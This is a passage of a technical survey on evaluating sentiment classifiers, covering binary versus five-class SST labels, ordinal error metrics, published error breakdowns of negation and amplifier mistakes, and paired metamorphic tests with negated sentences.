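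To compare a five-class model with binary ones, a researcher can collapse its output into two classes. Merging the predicted labels is simple, but a prediction of "neutral" has no binary equivalent. Adding up the probabilities avoids this problem, because the binary label is positive if positive and very positive together have more probability than negative and very negative. The two methods can give different labels. If a model gives the five classes, from very negative to very positive, probabilities of 0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.28 and 0.27, the most likely single label is negative, but the two positive classes total 0.55 and the two negative classes 0.35. Researchers who collapse labels need to state which method they used.

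In the course notebook *Supervised sentiment*, Potts (2020) works mainly with two or three classes. The three-class version merges "very negative" with "negative" and "very positive" with "positive" but keeps neutral, so it shows polarity and neutral errors and hides only strength errors. Potts argues that the five labels don't form a single order, because strength increases from neutral towards both "very negative" and "very positive". On this view, polarity and strength are separate questions, which is a good reason to count their errors separately.

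### Metrics that take order into account

Plain accuracy treats every wrong label alike. Potts calls the usual five-class test "particularly punishing" for this reason, since mistaking very negative for negative costs as much as mistaking it for very positive. Kasa, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification*, use three measures that depend on distance. With the classes numbered from 1 to 5, $y_i$ as the correct class and $\hat{y}_i$ as the predicted one, the first two are the mean absolute error and the mean squared error:

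$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - \hat{y}_i| \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$$

The other is off-by-one accuracy, the share of predictions no more than one class from the correct label.

These measures can rank the same models differently. In the "never" example, the model that ignores the negator is off by two, one and one classes, while the model that reverses the sign is off by zero, one and three.

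| Measure | Ignores "never" | Reverses the sign | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy | 0% | 33% | reverses |
| off-by-one accuracy | 67% | 67% | tie |
| MAE | 1.33 | 1.33 | tie |
| MSE | 2.00 | 3.33 | ignores |

Off-by-one accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model handles degree adverbs, because it counts every strength error as correct. It is more useful for negation, because a polarity error is always off by at least two classes. The share of predictions that are off by two or more is therefore an upper limit on the share of polarity errors.

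A model can also do well on these measures by predicting classes near the middle of the scale. One that labelled every SST-5 training sentence neutral would have an accuracy of 19% but an off-by-one accuracy of 72%. *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (2019), which describes a shared task on classifying tweets, calculates MAE separately for each of the five classes and averages the results, so that common classes don't dominate. Always answering "neutral" gives 1.2 on that measure, and the winning system scored 0.719. Only two of the 11 teams used a method that took the order of the classes into account. *Distilling Literary Sentiment from LLM Annotations into an Ordinal BERT Model* (2026) uses a test set of 1,923 sentences from a Hemingway novel. Most are neutral, so it reports separate results for the 305 that are not.

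### Missing neutrals, training loss and noisy ratings

Besides placing the boundaries differently, SST-2 drops neutral sentences, which removes many of the cases where the effect of a negator is hardest to judge. Socher and colleagues observe that a negated criticism need not become positive. The phrases with "not bad" or "not terrible" that remain in SST-2 are those that judges rated clearly positive or clearly negative. A model that treats every negated criticism as praise will therefore score higher on SST-2 than it should.

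Training can add to the problem. Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for one example is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class $y$. The formula ignores how the model divides the remaining probability. If the correct label is very positive and the model gives it 0.5, the loss is 0.69 whether the other half goes to positive or to very negative. Kasa and colleagues compare this with ordinal log loss, which weights each wrong class by its distance from the right one:

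$$-\sum_{k \neq y} |k - y|^{\alpha} \log(1 - p_k)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the loss is still 0.69 when the other half goes to positive, but 2.77 when it goes to very negative.

The choice of loss makes little difference to a reasonably large model. When Kasa and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with ordinal log loss in BERT-base, off-by-one accuracy on SST-5, which counts predictions within one class of the correct label, rose from 92.5% to 92.7%, while F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.484 to 0.456. Off-by-one accuracy rose more in a much smaller BERT, from 85.2% to 87.0%. *Improved Text Emotion Prediction Using Combined Valence and Arousal Ordinal Classification* (2024) likewise found that training with ordered labels made errors less severe without raising accuracy much.

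In a further experiment, Kasa and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-7B to write the class name after each sentence, then repeated this with the names replaced by animals such as "cat" and "zebra". Animal names don't indicate the order of the classes, yet 97.5% of predictions were within one class of the correct one, compared with 97.9% for meaningful names. The model probably learns most of the order from the sentences themselves, since mildly positive reviews are more like very positive ones than very negative ones.

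Noise in the human ratings matters more. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that a fifth of answers differ from the majority's even when people only have to pick the most and least positive of four terms. The variance that Socher and colleagues report implies a standard error of about 0.15 for an SST score on the scale from -1 to 1. Even a perfect model that always gave the average opinion of an unlimited number of judges would disagree with the published SST-5 label about a quarter of the time, assuming independent, normally distributed errors and scores spread evenly within classes.

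On SST-2 the same model would be wrong about 1% of the time, because SST-2 omits neutral sentences. This leaves a gap of 0.4 between the two classes, and noise rarely moves a score that far past 0. These are rough estimates, partly because the variance is an average over all phrases, and full sentences may be easier or harder to rate. They suggest that a five-class accuracy well below 100% does not prove that a model misreads modifiers.

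### Accuracy with two labels and with five

The published accuracies below, all for full sentences, show how large the gap is. The older figures come from Socher and colleagues. The BERT results come from *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (Munikar, Shakya and Shrestha, 2019), which also quotes the BiLSTM result.

| Model | SST-2 accuracy | SST-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| linear classifier on word counts (SVM) | 79.4% | 40.7% |
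| average of word vectors | 80.1% | 32.7% |
| RNTN | 85.4% | 45.7% |
| BiLSTM | 87.5% | 49.1% |
| BERT-base | 91.2% | 53.2% |
| BERT-large | 93.1% | 55.5% |

Some of the accuracy gap between SST-2 and SST-5 is due to the number of labels. Always choosing the most common class would be right for 52% of SST-2's training sentences and 27% of SST-5's. Models can also rank differently on the two tests. Averaging word vectors does slightly better than the linear classifier on SST-2 but eight points worse on SST-5.

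Between the RNTN and BERT-large, the binary error rate fell by more than half, from 14.6% to 6.9%, while the five-class error rate fell by less than a fifth, from 54.3% to 44.5%. BERT-large misclassifies about 126 test sentences on SST-2 and 983 on SST-5. At most 389 of those 983 sentences are neutral, so at least 594 are labeled positive or negative. If the five-class model confuses positive with negative about as often as the binary model does, most of these 594 errors are wrong about strength or wrongly predict "neutral".

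Accuracy on all phrases is much higher (80.7% for the RNTN with five classes), but that doesn't show that the model classifies phrases like "isn't bad" well. Socher and colleagues found that most short phrases are neutral, and many are fragments or single words like "the".

SST-5 scores have risen slowly in the several years since the BERT results. *The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration* (2026) calls the gains after 2019 "very moderate". The Erdős Institute's *Stanford Sentiment Treebank with 5 labels*, an undated project summary, gives 59.8% as the best result on a public leaderboard. Kasa and colleagues' Llama-7B reached an F1 of 0.608.

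The Llama result is the most informative because it includes MAE (0.407), MSE (0.454) and off-by-one accuracy (97.9%). If no prediction missed by four classes, these figures imply about 62% of predictions were correct, 36% missed by one class, 2% by two and 0.1% by three. Polarity errors therefore affected at most about 2% of the sentences. Nearly all the mistakes were strength errors or confusions between neutral and a neighbouring class, and a binary test would have shown almost none of them. Strong labels are also over-represented among the errors that several models share.

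Prompted models also seem to have difficulty with neutral texts. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a GPT and a Gemini model with various prompts. Accuracy was 85–95% on SST-2 but 50–72% on SB10k, a set of German tweets with a neutral class. With the basic prompt, GPT correctly labelled 52% of the neutral tweets and Gemini 37%, and most of the tweets they labelled negative were not negative. The change of language and genre may account for part of the drop.

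Prompt wording can also shift a binary score more than many changes to the model do. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), a model with three billion parameters had accuracies from 79% to 88% on SST-2 across four versions of the prompt.

### Testing negators and intensifiers separately

None of these overall scores shows which errors come from modifiers. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2017) came closer in *Linguistically Regularized LSTM for Sentiment Classification*. They built a model with separate components for negators and for intensity words such as "very", "terribly" and "too", then removed each component in turn.

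Their model is an LSTM that predicts a distribution over the sentiment classes at every word. Since most modifiers precede what they modify, it reads from right to left, but there is also a bidirectional version. For "not interesting", it first predicts a distribution $p_{t-1}$ for "interesting" and then a distribution $p_t$ after reading "not". Every negator $m$ has its own matrix $T_m$, which the model learns and which turns the earlier distribution into an expected new one:

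$$p'_{t-1} = \text{softmax}(T_m \, p_{t-1})$$

During training, the model pays a penalty if its actual prediction is too far from the expected one:

$$L_t = \max(0, \; D(p_t, p'_{t-1}) - M)$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two distributions and $M$ is a margin within which there is no penalty. Intensity words have matrices of the same kind. Two more penalties apply to ordinary words, which should leave the distribution roughly unchanged, and to sentiment words, which should shift it. The total loss is the usual cross-entropy plus all the penalties.

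With five classes, each matrix has 25 entries, so "not" can turn very negative into neutral and positive into negative. This is more flexible than the reversing or shifting rule. But the matrix takes only the argument's sentiment as input, not its words. If the model gives "good", "easy" and "better" the same distribution, the matrix for "never" will produce the same result for all three. The model also does not identify a negator's scope.

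Qian and colleagues tested the model on SST-5 and on Movie Review (MR), the binary dataset from which Socher and colleagues built SST. To see the effect of each component, they measured accuracy separately on test sentences that contain a negator and on those that contain an intensity word.

| Model | Negators, MR (binary) | Negators, SST-5 | Intensity words, MR (binary) | Intensity words, SST-5 |
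|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain BiLSTM | 72.0% | 39.8% | 83.2% | 48.8% |
| full model without the matrices for that type of word | 74.2% | 41.6% | 85.2% | 50.0% |
| full model | 78.5% | 44.4% | 87.1% | 53.2% |

Removing the negator matrices lowered the score by 4.3 points on the binary task and 2.8 on the five-class task, while removing the intensity matrices lowered it by 1.9 and 3.2 points. Negators therefore mattered more than intensity words on the binary task but slightly less on the five-class task, as the label boundaries would suggest.

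This pattern holds only in part when gains are measured as the share of errors removed. The binary task has fewer errors, so a one-point gain removes a larger share of them. Adding the negator matrices removed 17% of the binary errors and 5% of the five-class errors, while adding the intensity matrices removed 13% and 6%. Negators still help more than intensity words on the binary task, and intensity words still help more on the five-class task. But by this measure, intensity words no longer matter more with five labels than with two.

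The differences also involve few sentences. Qian and colleagues report that 14% of test sentences contain a negator, which is about 310 in SST-5, so a 2.8-point difference on them is about nine sentences. Removing the negator matrices lowered accuracy on the whole SST-5 test set by 1.0 point, but sentences with negators account for only 0.4 of that. The other 0.6 must come from sentences without negators, on which the matrices have no direct effect. Differences of about half a point may therefore be chance variation between training runs.

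MR and SST differ in the source of their labels as well as the number, because MR still has the reviewer-based labels that SST replaced. For example, MR labels "Light, cute and forgettable." positive, but SST's readers gave it an average of 0.6 out of 1. According to the SST readme, reproduced in FinClip's *Stanford Sentiment Treebank V1.0数据集*, a score of exactly 0.6 counts as neutral. MR therefore keeps lukewarm snippets that SST-2 would drop as neutral, and a small shift in sentiment can decide their label.

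Qian and colleagues counted how adding "most" changed a phrase's predicted label. In 42 phrases the prediction only became stronger, as in "most irresponsible picture". In another 25 it changed from neutral to positive or negative, as in "most plain". A binary classifier has no neutral label, so in phrases like these an intensifier can determine whether it predicts positive or negative. This may help explain why intensity words affected the binary results at all.

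## Sorting real errors by linguistic phenomenon

The choice of labels determines which mistakes a test can detect, but finding out how many of them involve modifiers requires reading the misclassified texts and noting the linguistic phenomena in each. An error breakdown is a count of a model's mistakes by phenomenon. The main one for sentiment is in *Sentiment analysis is not solved!* (Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2019), the source of the "awfully derivative story" example.

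### How to build an error breakdown

Barnes and colleagues used a linear classifier on word counts, a BiLSTM, ELMo and a fine-tuned BERT. ELMo is a 2018 network that, like BERT, gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence, but it computes the vector with LSTMs. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model on each of six datasets and tested it on other sentences from the same dataset, so no model was tested on an unfamiliar kind of text.

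A single model's errors include many accidents of its training run, so Barnes and colleagues collected only the sentences that all four models got wrong. These made up 1,113 of about 7,160 sentences.

Some of the shared errors come from wrong gold labels (the human labels that a dataset treats as correct). A model that classifies such a sentence correctly is marked wrong. To find these cases, the annotator recorded the polarity of each sentence without regard to its gold label. This revealed 277 wrong labels, a quarter of the shared errors, and left 836 sentences.

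| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Missed by all four | Wrong gold label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPQA | news | 3 | 39 | 6 | 33 |
| OpeNER | hotel reviews | 4 | 29 | 6 | 23 |
| SemEval | tweets | 3 | 249 | 98 | 151 |
| SST | film reviews | 5 | 452 | 91 | 361 |
| Täckström | product reviews | 3 | 129 | 34 | 95 |
| Thelwall | microblog posts | 3 | 215 | 42 | 173 |
| Total | | | 1,113 | 277 | 836 |

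The 277 wrong labels make up only 4% of the test sentences. They are concentrated among the shared errors because when all four models classify a mislabeled sentence correctly, all four are marked wrong. Anyone who collects shared errors without checking the labels will blame the models for many annotator mistakes.

The next step is to set the categories, each with a definition or an example. Barnes and colleagues took most of theirs from earlier work and added three they needed while annotating (wrong label, no sentiment, and unusual word formation such as "fan-freakin-tastic"). The counts depend on how the categories are defined. *Recurrent Neural Network for Text Classification with Multi-Task Learning* (2016) has an informal breakdown with only two categories, and puts "Still, I thought it could have been more" under complicated sentence structure, along with the double negation "it never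 fails to engage us". Barnes and colleagues put the first sentence under modality.

The annotator then tags every sentence with all the categories that apply. Excluding the tag for wrong labels, the 1,113 sentences received 1,538 tags, or about 1.4 each. In the notes published with the 836 sentences, Barnes cites a review that begins "It won't bust your gut -- and it's not intended to". It has four tags (positive, idioms, negated, and sarcasm or irony), and its gold label appears to be neutral. The sentence counts as a negation error, but the idiom or the irony may be what misled the models. A tag records that a phenomenon is present and doesn't show that it caused the mistake. *A Benchmark Study on Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering Research* (2018), which covers texts by software developers, adds that several difficulties may together cause an error that none would cause alone.

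Since tagging involves judgement, at least two people should tag the same texts and measure how often they agree. Barnes and colleagues report no agreement figure. The omission matters less for negation than for irony, because a "not" is easy to see. Deciding whether a sentiment word lies within its scope still takes judgement, though.

The last step is to tag a sample of correctly classified sentences in the same way. Without this sample, nobody can tell whether a phenomenon is more common in the errors than in the sentences the model gets right. Barnes and colleagues did this only for negation.

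### What all four models missed

Wrong labels are the most frequent tag, followed by no sentiment (214), mixed sentiment (185) and non-standard spelling (180). These last three have little to do with modifiers, and the four categories for modifiers are much smaller.

| Category | Example from the guidelines | Tags | Probable number among the 836 |
|---|---|---|---|
| negation | It was not good. | 97 | 88 |
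| amplifier | It was really good. | 79 | 72 |
| shifter | They denied him the scholarship. | 50 | 45 |
| reducer | It was kind of bad. | 13 | 13 |

The counts in the third column seem to cover all 1,113 sentences, although Barnes and colleagues present them as counts for the 836. The 185 mixed sentences, for instance, include 34 whose gold label the annotator rejected. The last column is inferred from published accuracies. One model got 23.9% of the negated sentences right and another got 38.6%. These percentages fit 21 and 34 sentences out of 88, but no whole number out of 97 gives either one. The sample output in Barnes's notes also fits 88.

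In the lecture slides *Is it time to move beyond sentence classification?* (2021), Barnes sorts the categories by cause. Wrong labels and mixed sentiment are annotation problems, and spelling and emoji are data problems. Negation, modality, amplifiers, shifters and reducers are problems of the set-up, in which a model sees only one label for a whole sentence. These five categories have 277 tags in total, the same as the number of wrong labels.

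Of the 79 amplified sentences, 71 contain an amplifier other than "very", such as "super", "incredibly" or "so". Barnes and colleagues didn't count the amplifiers in correctly classified sentences, so we can't tell from these figures whether models handle "very" better than rarer amplifiers. That conclusion would follow only if "very" made up clearly more than a tenth of the amplifiers in the correctly classified sentences.

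Shifters are verbs such as "abandon", "lessen" and "reject", which usually push positive words in a negative direction. "Miss" is the most common shifter among the errors. Reducers are downtoners and similar expressions, including "kind of", "all that" and "less", although "less" affects human ratings more like a negator. The category has only 13 sentences, so reclassifying a handful would change its size considerably.

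### Is negation over-represented?

A count of 97 sounds like a lot of negation errors. To interpret it, one has to know how often negation occurs in sentences generally, which is its base rate. The comparison works because of Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{negated} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{negated})} = \frac{P(\text{error} \mid \text{negated})}{P(\text{error})}$$

If negation is twice as common among the errors as among all sentences, negated sentences are twice as likely as the average sentence to be misclassified. If it is equally common in both, negated sentences are misclassified at the average rate.

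Negated sentences make up 9% (97 of 1,113) or 11% (88 of 836) of the errors. Even dividing the larger negated count by the smaller total (97 of 836) gives only 12%.

How often negation appears in SST depends on what counts as negation. Qian and colleagues found a negator in 14% of the test sentences. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, ran an automatic detector over SST-2 and found negation in 16.0% of its 70,042 texts, most of which are phrases from the training trees. In the validation set of 872 whole sentences, the detector found negation in 263, or 30%. This count includes negative prefixes and suffixes, as in "unpleasant". Words such as "not", "no" and "never" account for 72% of the cases, which would put them in roughly 22% of the sentences.

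All of these base rates are higher than the share of negated sentences among the errors. With Qian and colleagues' 14%, the ratio is about 0.75, so negated sentences would be a little less likely than others to be misclassified by all four models. The 97 errors are no evidence that negated sentences are overrepresented.

They aren't good evidence of a deficit either, because the two sides of the comparison don't match. Fewer than half of the 836 sentences come from SST, and negation rates vary a lot between kinds of text. *Using Structured Representation and Data* (2019) found explicit negation words in 26% of tweets from customer-service conversations and quotes 13.5% for another Twitter collection. It also found that 247 of 2,921 such words negated nothing, so a keyword search gives a higher count than a careful human annotator would.

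The comparison should also match sentences by gold label, because negation is more frequent in negative reviews than in positive ones, according to *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (2021). Negative sentences make up 42% of the 836 errors but only 28% of the test sentences, so the errors should contain more negation than average even if negation caused no difficulty. Matching by label would lower the ratio further.

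A single model can still do worse on negated sentences. On SST-5 sentences with a negator, Qian and colleagues' plain BiLSTM was about nine points less accurate than a BiLSTM usually is on the whole test set. The gap nearly disappears with two labels and a stronger model. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT, on SST-2, its F1 was 0.93 on sentences with negation and 0.94 on those without.

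### Relevant and irrelevant negation

For negation, Barnes and colleagues compared misclassified sentences with correctly classified ones. They analysed 100 sentences (it isn't clear whether in total or of each kind) and measured several properties that might make a negator hard to handle.

| | Correctly classified | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| average distance from negator to sentiment word | 2.5 words | 2.7 words |
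| negator applies to a whole clause | 3% | 8% |
| irrelevant negation | 80% | 25% |

No negator was harder than the others. If models lost track of negators over long stretches of text, the distances over which negators act should differ, but they hardly do. Clausal negation, as in "I don't think it is a particularly interesting film", is more common among the errors (8% versus 3%), but the samples are so small that the difference could be chance.

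The difference in irrelevant negation is far too large for that. A model that ignored negators altogether would get sentences with irrelevant negation right but make a mistake when "good" is in the scope of "not". Most of the negation in its correct answers would then be irrelevant and most of the negation in its errors relevant, which is the pattern in the table. Barnes and colleagues conclude that classifiers "learn to ignore most occurrences of negation".

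The strength of the pattern can be expressed as an odds ratio, which doesn't depend on how many sentences of each kind they sampled:

$$\frac{0.75 / 0.25}{0.20 / 0.80} = 12$$

The odds of an error are thus twelve times as high when the negation is relevant. The later paper *Recursive Neural Networks with Bottlenecks Diagnose (Non-)Compositionality*, which reuses the categories for SST test sentences, instead describes the finding as irrelevant negation "throwing models off". That would require irrelevant negation to be more common among the errors, but it is less common.

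The way Barnes and colleagues selected errors weakens their conclusion. They include a sentence only if the word-count classifier also misclassifies it, and that classifier cannot treat "not" as a reversal. Suppose BERT misclassifies 10% of negated sentences whether or not the negation is relevant, while the word-count classifier misclassifies 80% of those with relevant negation and 20% of those with irrelevant negation. If the two models err independently, both misclassify 8% of the sentences with relevant negation and 2% of those with irrelevant negation. Relevant negation would then seem to cause errors four times as often, although BERT in this example handles both kinds equally well. Some of the factor of twelve may therefore come from the word-count classifier, the weakest model in the group.

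The same selection leaves out most of BERT's errors. BERT's accuracy on SST was 53.0%, or about 1,040 errors, and only 452 of these are among the shared ones. The annotator never sees the mistakes BERT makes on modifiers when a simpler model avoids them.

Hossain and colleagues avoid this problem because they measured one model on all the sentences. They read the 263 validation sentences with negation and called a negation important if removing it would change the correct label. The "not" in "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" is important, but the "unrelenting" in "sheer, unrelenting wretchedness" is unimportant. This distinction is close to the one between relevant and irrelevant negation, but a negator can have a sentiment word in its scope and still leave the sentence's label unchanged. They judged 63% of the negations unimportant, so a model that ignored every negator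 could still classify most negated sentences in SST-2 correctly.

RoBERTa's F1 was 0.95 on sentences with unimportant negation and 0.86 on sentences with important negation, where removing the negator changes the label. Important negation therefore causes extra errors, but RoBERTa doesn't simply ignore negators, at least with binary labels. A model that did would get nearly all the important cases wrong and score far below 0.86.

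RoBERTa might have learned to treat "not" as a mildly negative word instead of combining each negator with its argument. *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* found that negators in negative reviews mostly accompany positive words. A sentence with a negated compliment is usually negative, so counting "not" as one more negative word would often give the right label without accounting for scope. This would fail on negated criticism, so the error rates for "not good" and "not bad" need to be reported separately, which neither breakdown does.

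### The effect of mixing label sets

Barnes and colleagues' collection combines datasets with three, four and five labels, so what counts as an error varies between them. A tweet labelled positive counts as an error only if a model called it neutral or negative, but a film review labelled very positive counts as one even if all four models called it positive.

The effect is visible in the rate at which sentences with each gold label defeated all four models.

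| Gold label | Test sentences | Missed by all four | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| very negative | 294 | 106 | 36% |
| negative | 1,742 | 299 | 17% |
| neutral | 2,249 | 303 | 13% |
| positive | 2,402 | 296 | 12% |
| very positive | 475 | 109 | 23% |

Only SST and OpeNER have the two strong labels, and SST also has the most shared errors, so part of the contrast could be due to the dataset rather than the label. But the pattern also holds within SST. Of its 361 remaining errors, 99 are labelled very negative and 87 very positive. These make up 52% of the errors, while strong labels make up 28% of all SST sentences. A strongly labelled sentence was therefore nearly three times as likely as any other to be in the collection (about 30% against 11%).

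Barnes and colleagues attribute this to the language of strong opinions. Harsh reviews are often ironic or understated, as in "Better at putting you to sleep than a sound machine", and enthusiastic ones use unusual words. But the label set would produce some of the same pattern even with plain language, because misjudging the strength of an opinion counts as an error only where there are strong labels. Nobody has reported how many of the 186 errors are of this kind. One could find out from the predictions by merging the strong labels with the weaker ones and counting how many errors disappear.

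Some of the 186 errors may come from the gold labels rather than the models. Barnes and colleagues removed a gold label only if the annotator found its polarity wrong, so labels stayed in when only their strength was in dispute. The annotator tagged 122 sentences as strong, but 215 of the shared errors have a strong gold label. The tag may refer to strong wording rather than to the sentence as a whole, but if the annotator didn't find strong sentiment in many of these sentences, we can hardly expect models to classify them as strong.

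The amplifier count is particularly hard to interpret because it combines different kinds of mistakes, each counted as one error. Barnes and colleagues report that amplifiers occur mainly in negative and very positive errors. In a very positive film review, the model probably underrated the amplifier. In a negative tweet, it must have predicted positive or neutral, perhaps because it took "awfully" or "super" for a sentiment word in its own right. In a negative film review, it might have overrated the amplifier and predicted very negative.

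### A taxonomy of the hardest cases

de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*, a paper for the CoNLL conference, used only binary labels, which removes strength errors altogether. Their texts are Amazon product reviews and two sets of film-review snippets, PangMovie and VaderMovie. They write that Barnes and colleagues did not focus on the hardest cases, which is incorrect, since both papers select texts that every model missed.

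De Andrade and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT model for each dataset and fed its vectors to four standard classifiers, which they used alongside BERT's own. All five classifiers therefore received the same representation of each text, and their F1 scores are within half a percentage point of each other, so selecting texts that all five misclassify is not much stricter than selecting texts that BERT misclassifies. The classifiers are less varied than those used for the 2019 collection, but no weak model affects which errors are selected.

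Eight evaluators, half of them computer scientists and half linguists, reviewed 180 misclassified texts, 60 from each of three datasets. Four evaluators judged each text, seeing its human-assigned gold label and the model's prediction. They first decided whether the label or the prediction was wrong. They then chose one reason from a list of six, including sarcasm, ambivalence (praise and criticism in balance), a lack of clues in the text, and a wrong prediction despite available clues. In a second round, the texts in that last group were sorted by linguistic phenomenon.

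de Andrade and colleagues do report agreement, and criticise Barnes and colleagues for omitting it. The evaluators reached consensus on at least 86.7% of texts for the first question and 81.2% for the second. But two votes out of four count as consensus as long as the other two votes are split. With three possible answers to the first question, four people choosing at random would reach consensus in 63 of 81 cases, or 78%. For the second question, chance alone would give 65%. The distribution of votes is more convincing. On the first question, at least three evaluators agreed on 49 of the 60 Amazon texts, which is 82%, against the 33% that random choices would produce.

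The evaluators found wrong gold labels in 33% of the Amazon texts, 16.7% of PangMovie and 6.7% of VaderMovie. In total, 34 of the 180 texts (19%) had wrong labels, close to the quarter that Barnes and colleagues removed. PangMovie has 10,662 snippets, the same number as the collection from which Socher and colleagues built SST. It is evidently the same data with the original reviewer-based labels, so a fair number of mismatches is to be expected.

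Only 52 of the 180 texts reached the second round, 14 from Amazon, 16 from PangMovie and 22 from VaderMovie. For Amazon, comparisons and contrasts (such as sentences with "but") account for 54.6% of the errors, and negation is another major cause. An example is "Can't turn off the unit the fast charger work perfect." For VaderMovie, a third of the errors require world knowledge, such as a director's reputation, and amplifiers are the second most common cause. For PangMovie, idioms and new expressions are the most common cause. The order of the categories is not very reliable, because the groups are so small that a single text can change a percentage by several points.

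The single-answer format also affects how many errors count as negation errors. If evaluators put a sarcastic review with a negator under sarcasm, it never reaches the round that has a category for negation. In the 2019 scheme, the same review would have both tags. The two papers' negation counts are therefore not comparable, and a lower share in 2024 wouldn't show that models had improved.

The amplifier category has also changed its meaning. De Andrade and colleagues define an amplifier as a word that a model may read as expressing the opposite of the sentiment it amplifies, and give the example "Secretary is just too original to be ignored." Because the labels are binary, the evaluators would hardly ever see amplifiers that a model merely ignored.

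Unlike Barnes and colleagues, they didn't examine correctly classified texts for any category. The 52 texts show that negators and amplifiers occur in reviews that a fine-tuned BERT misclassifies but people find easy to classify. It is unknown whether these words occur more often in such reviews than in others.

### Breakdowns for large language models

The most similar error breakdowns for prompted language models cover messages by software developers, and their categories show almost nothing about modifiers. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested Llama 2-Chat, Vicuna and WizardLM on 584 texts, with and without examples in the prompt. All three models misclassified 46 of the texts in both settings.

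| Category | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| polar facts (neutral reports of good or bad events) | 16 | 35% |
| subjectivity in annotation | 13 | 28% |
| general error (the model missed an obvious clue) | 8 | 17% |
| politeness | 5 | 11% |
| implicit sentiment | 4 | 9% |

The breakdown has no category for negation, so it doesn't show how many errors negation caused, but several of the quoted errors contain it. "Yes, it did not cause message loss just unnecessary retransmits" appears under implicit sentiment, and "sorry I did not realize you were already there" under politeness. "Less likely to be blocked by paranoid firewall configurations" appears under subjectivity, because the gold label is negative and the evaluators thought the text positive. The models may have mishandled "less likely" there, or they may have interpreted the text as the evaluators did.

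Label sets also complicate this sorting, because some errors that look like misreadings of the text are failures to use an allowed label. One of the datasets has only the labels positive and negative, but the models sometimes answered "neutral", and Zhang and colleagues counted every such answer as wrong. With one of the prompts, Vicuna answered "neutral" for 19 of 76 texts with no examples and for 5 with five examples.

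Alfayez and Binkhonain (2026), in *Sentiment analysis for software engineering*, examined models that classify without labelled examples and again found that subjective annotation and polar facts were the main causes of error. However, their only generative model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, chosen in May 2024, so the result is a poor guide to the errors of current models. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) covers a wider range of texts and reports that language models have difficulty with strong polarity, sarcasm and irony. The difficulty with strong polarity matches the surplus of strong labels in the 2019 collection, and it is again unclear whether the models misread the text or only place the boundary between labels elsewhere.

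*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) offers a way to reduce that doubt. It sorts errors on ordered labels by distance. A prediction one class away from the gold label is a boundary error, and a prediction two or more classes away is a conceptual error. People then label a sample of the same texts, and the rate at which they miss the gold label serves as an estimate of how much error the task itself produces. Subtracting it leaves the part that is specific to the model:

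$$P^{\text{model}} = P^{\text{total}} - P^{\text{task}}$$

Boundary errors and conceptual errors are sorted separately by linguistic phenomenon. On SST-5, BERT-large has an error rate of 44.5%. Even a perfect model would miss an estimated quarter of the labels, so roughly 20 percentage points of that error are BERT-large's own.

Researchers cannot identify a modifier error from distance alone, because labeling "incredibly good" as merely positive and labeling a neutral text as positive are both one class off. Combining the method with tags for linguistic phenomena could answer many of the questions that existing breakdowns leave open. Researchers would have to tag all the test sentences, not only the errors, and then calculate the model's own error rate, with human disagreement subtracted, for sentences with relevant negation, irrelevant negation and no negation. People probably disagree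 more about phrases like "not bad" than about "good", so a model would look worse at negation than it is if researchers did not subtract that disagreement.

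## Tests that pair a sentence with its modified version

A paired test helps show whether a negator caused a mistake, which an error breakdown doesn't show. The tester adds or swaps one modifier in a sentence, keeps every other word, and states in advance how the label or score should change. When a model classifies the original correctly and the modified version wrongly, the modifier is the likely cause.

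Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, write the requirement as

$$P(f(x)) = g(P(x))$$

where $x$ is the original text, $f$ is the edit, $P$ is the model and $g$ is the change that the output should undergo. The tester has to know $g$ but doesn't need the correct label for $x$, so the method also works on unlabelled text.

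### The expected answer depends on the labels

The table shows a negation pair, which Socher and colleagues use as an example, and an amplifier pair.

| Original | Modified | Binary label | Five-class label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The movie was terrible. | The movie was not terrible. | none, if readers find it neutral | negative or neutral | rises |
| The movie was good. | The movie was extremely good. | stays positive | positive or very positive | rises |

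"Not terrible" doesn't necessarily mean good, so a test that requires the label "positive" will fail a model that correctly predicts "neutral". If the test instead accepts any rise in the score, it will pass a model whose score barely changes when "not" is added.

With binary labels, adding an amplifier such as "terribly" can reveal that a model treats the adverb as a sentiment word, for example if it labels "funny" positive and "terribly funny" negative. A model that ignores the adverb still passes, because the correct label is the same for both phrases. Five-class labels can reveal this second error if the adverb changes the phrase's correct class.

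Scores work best for testing amplifiers, but the test has to require a minimum rise. If it only requires that the score not fall, a model that ignores the adverb still passes. The minimum should come from human ratings of the same pair, since some adverbs hardly change a word's score.

### Negated film reviews

Socher and colleagues wrote two small sets of sentence pairs to check whether their recursive neural tensor network (RNTN) had learned negation. They reworded sentences from SST's development set to make them easy to negate, then wrote a negated version of each. Negating a positive sentence had to switch a model's prediction from positive to negative, while negating a negative one only had to increase the model's non-negative activation, the part of its output that goes to the neutral and positive classes.

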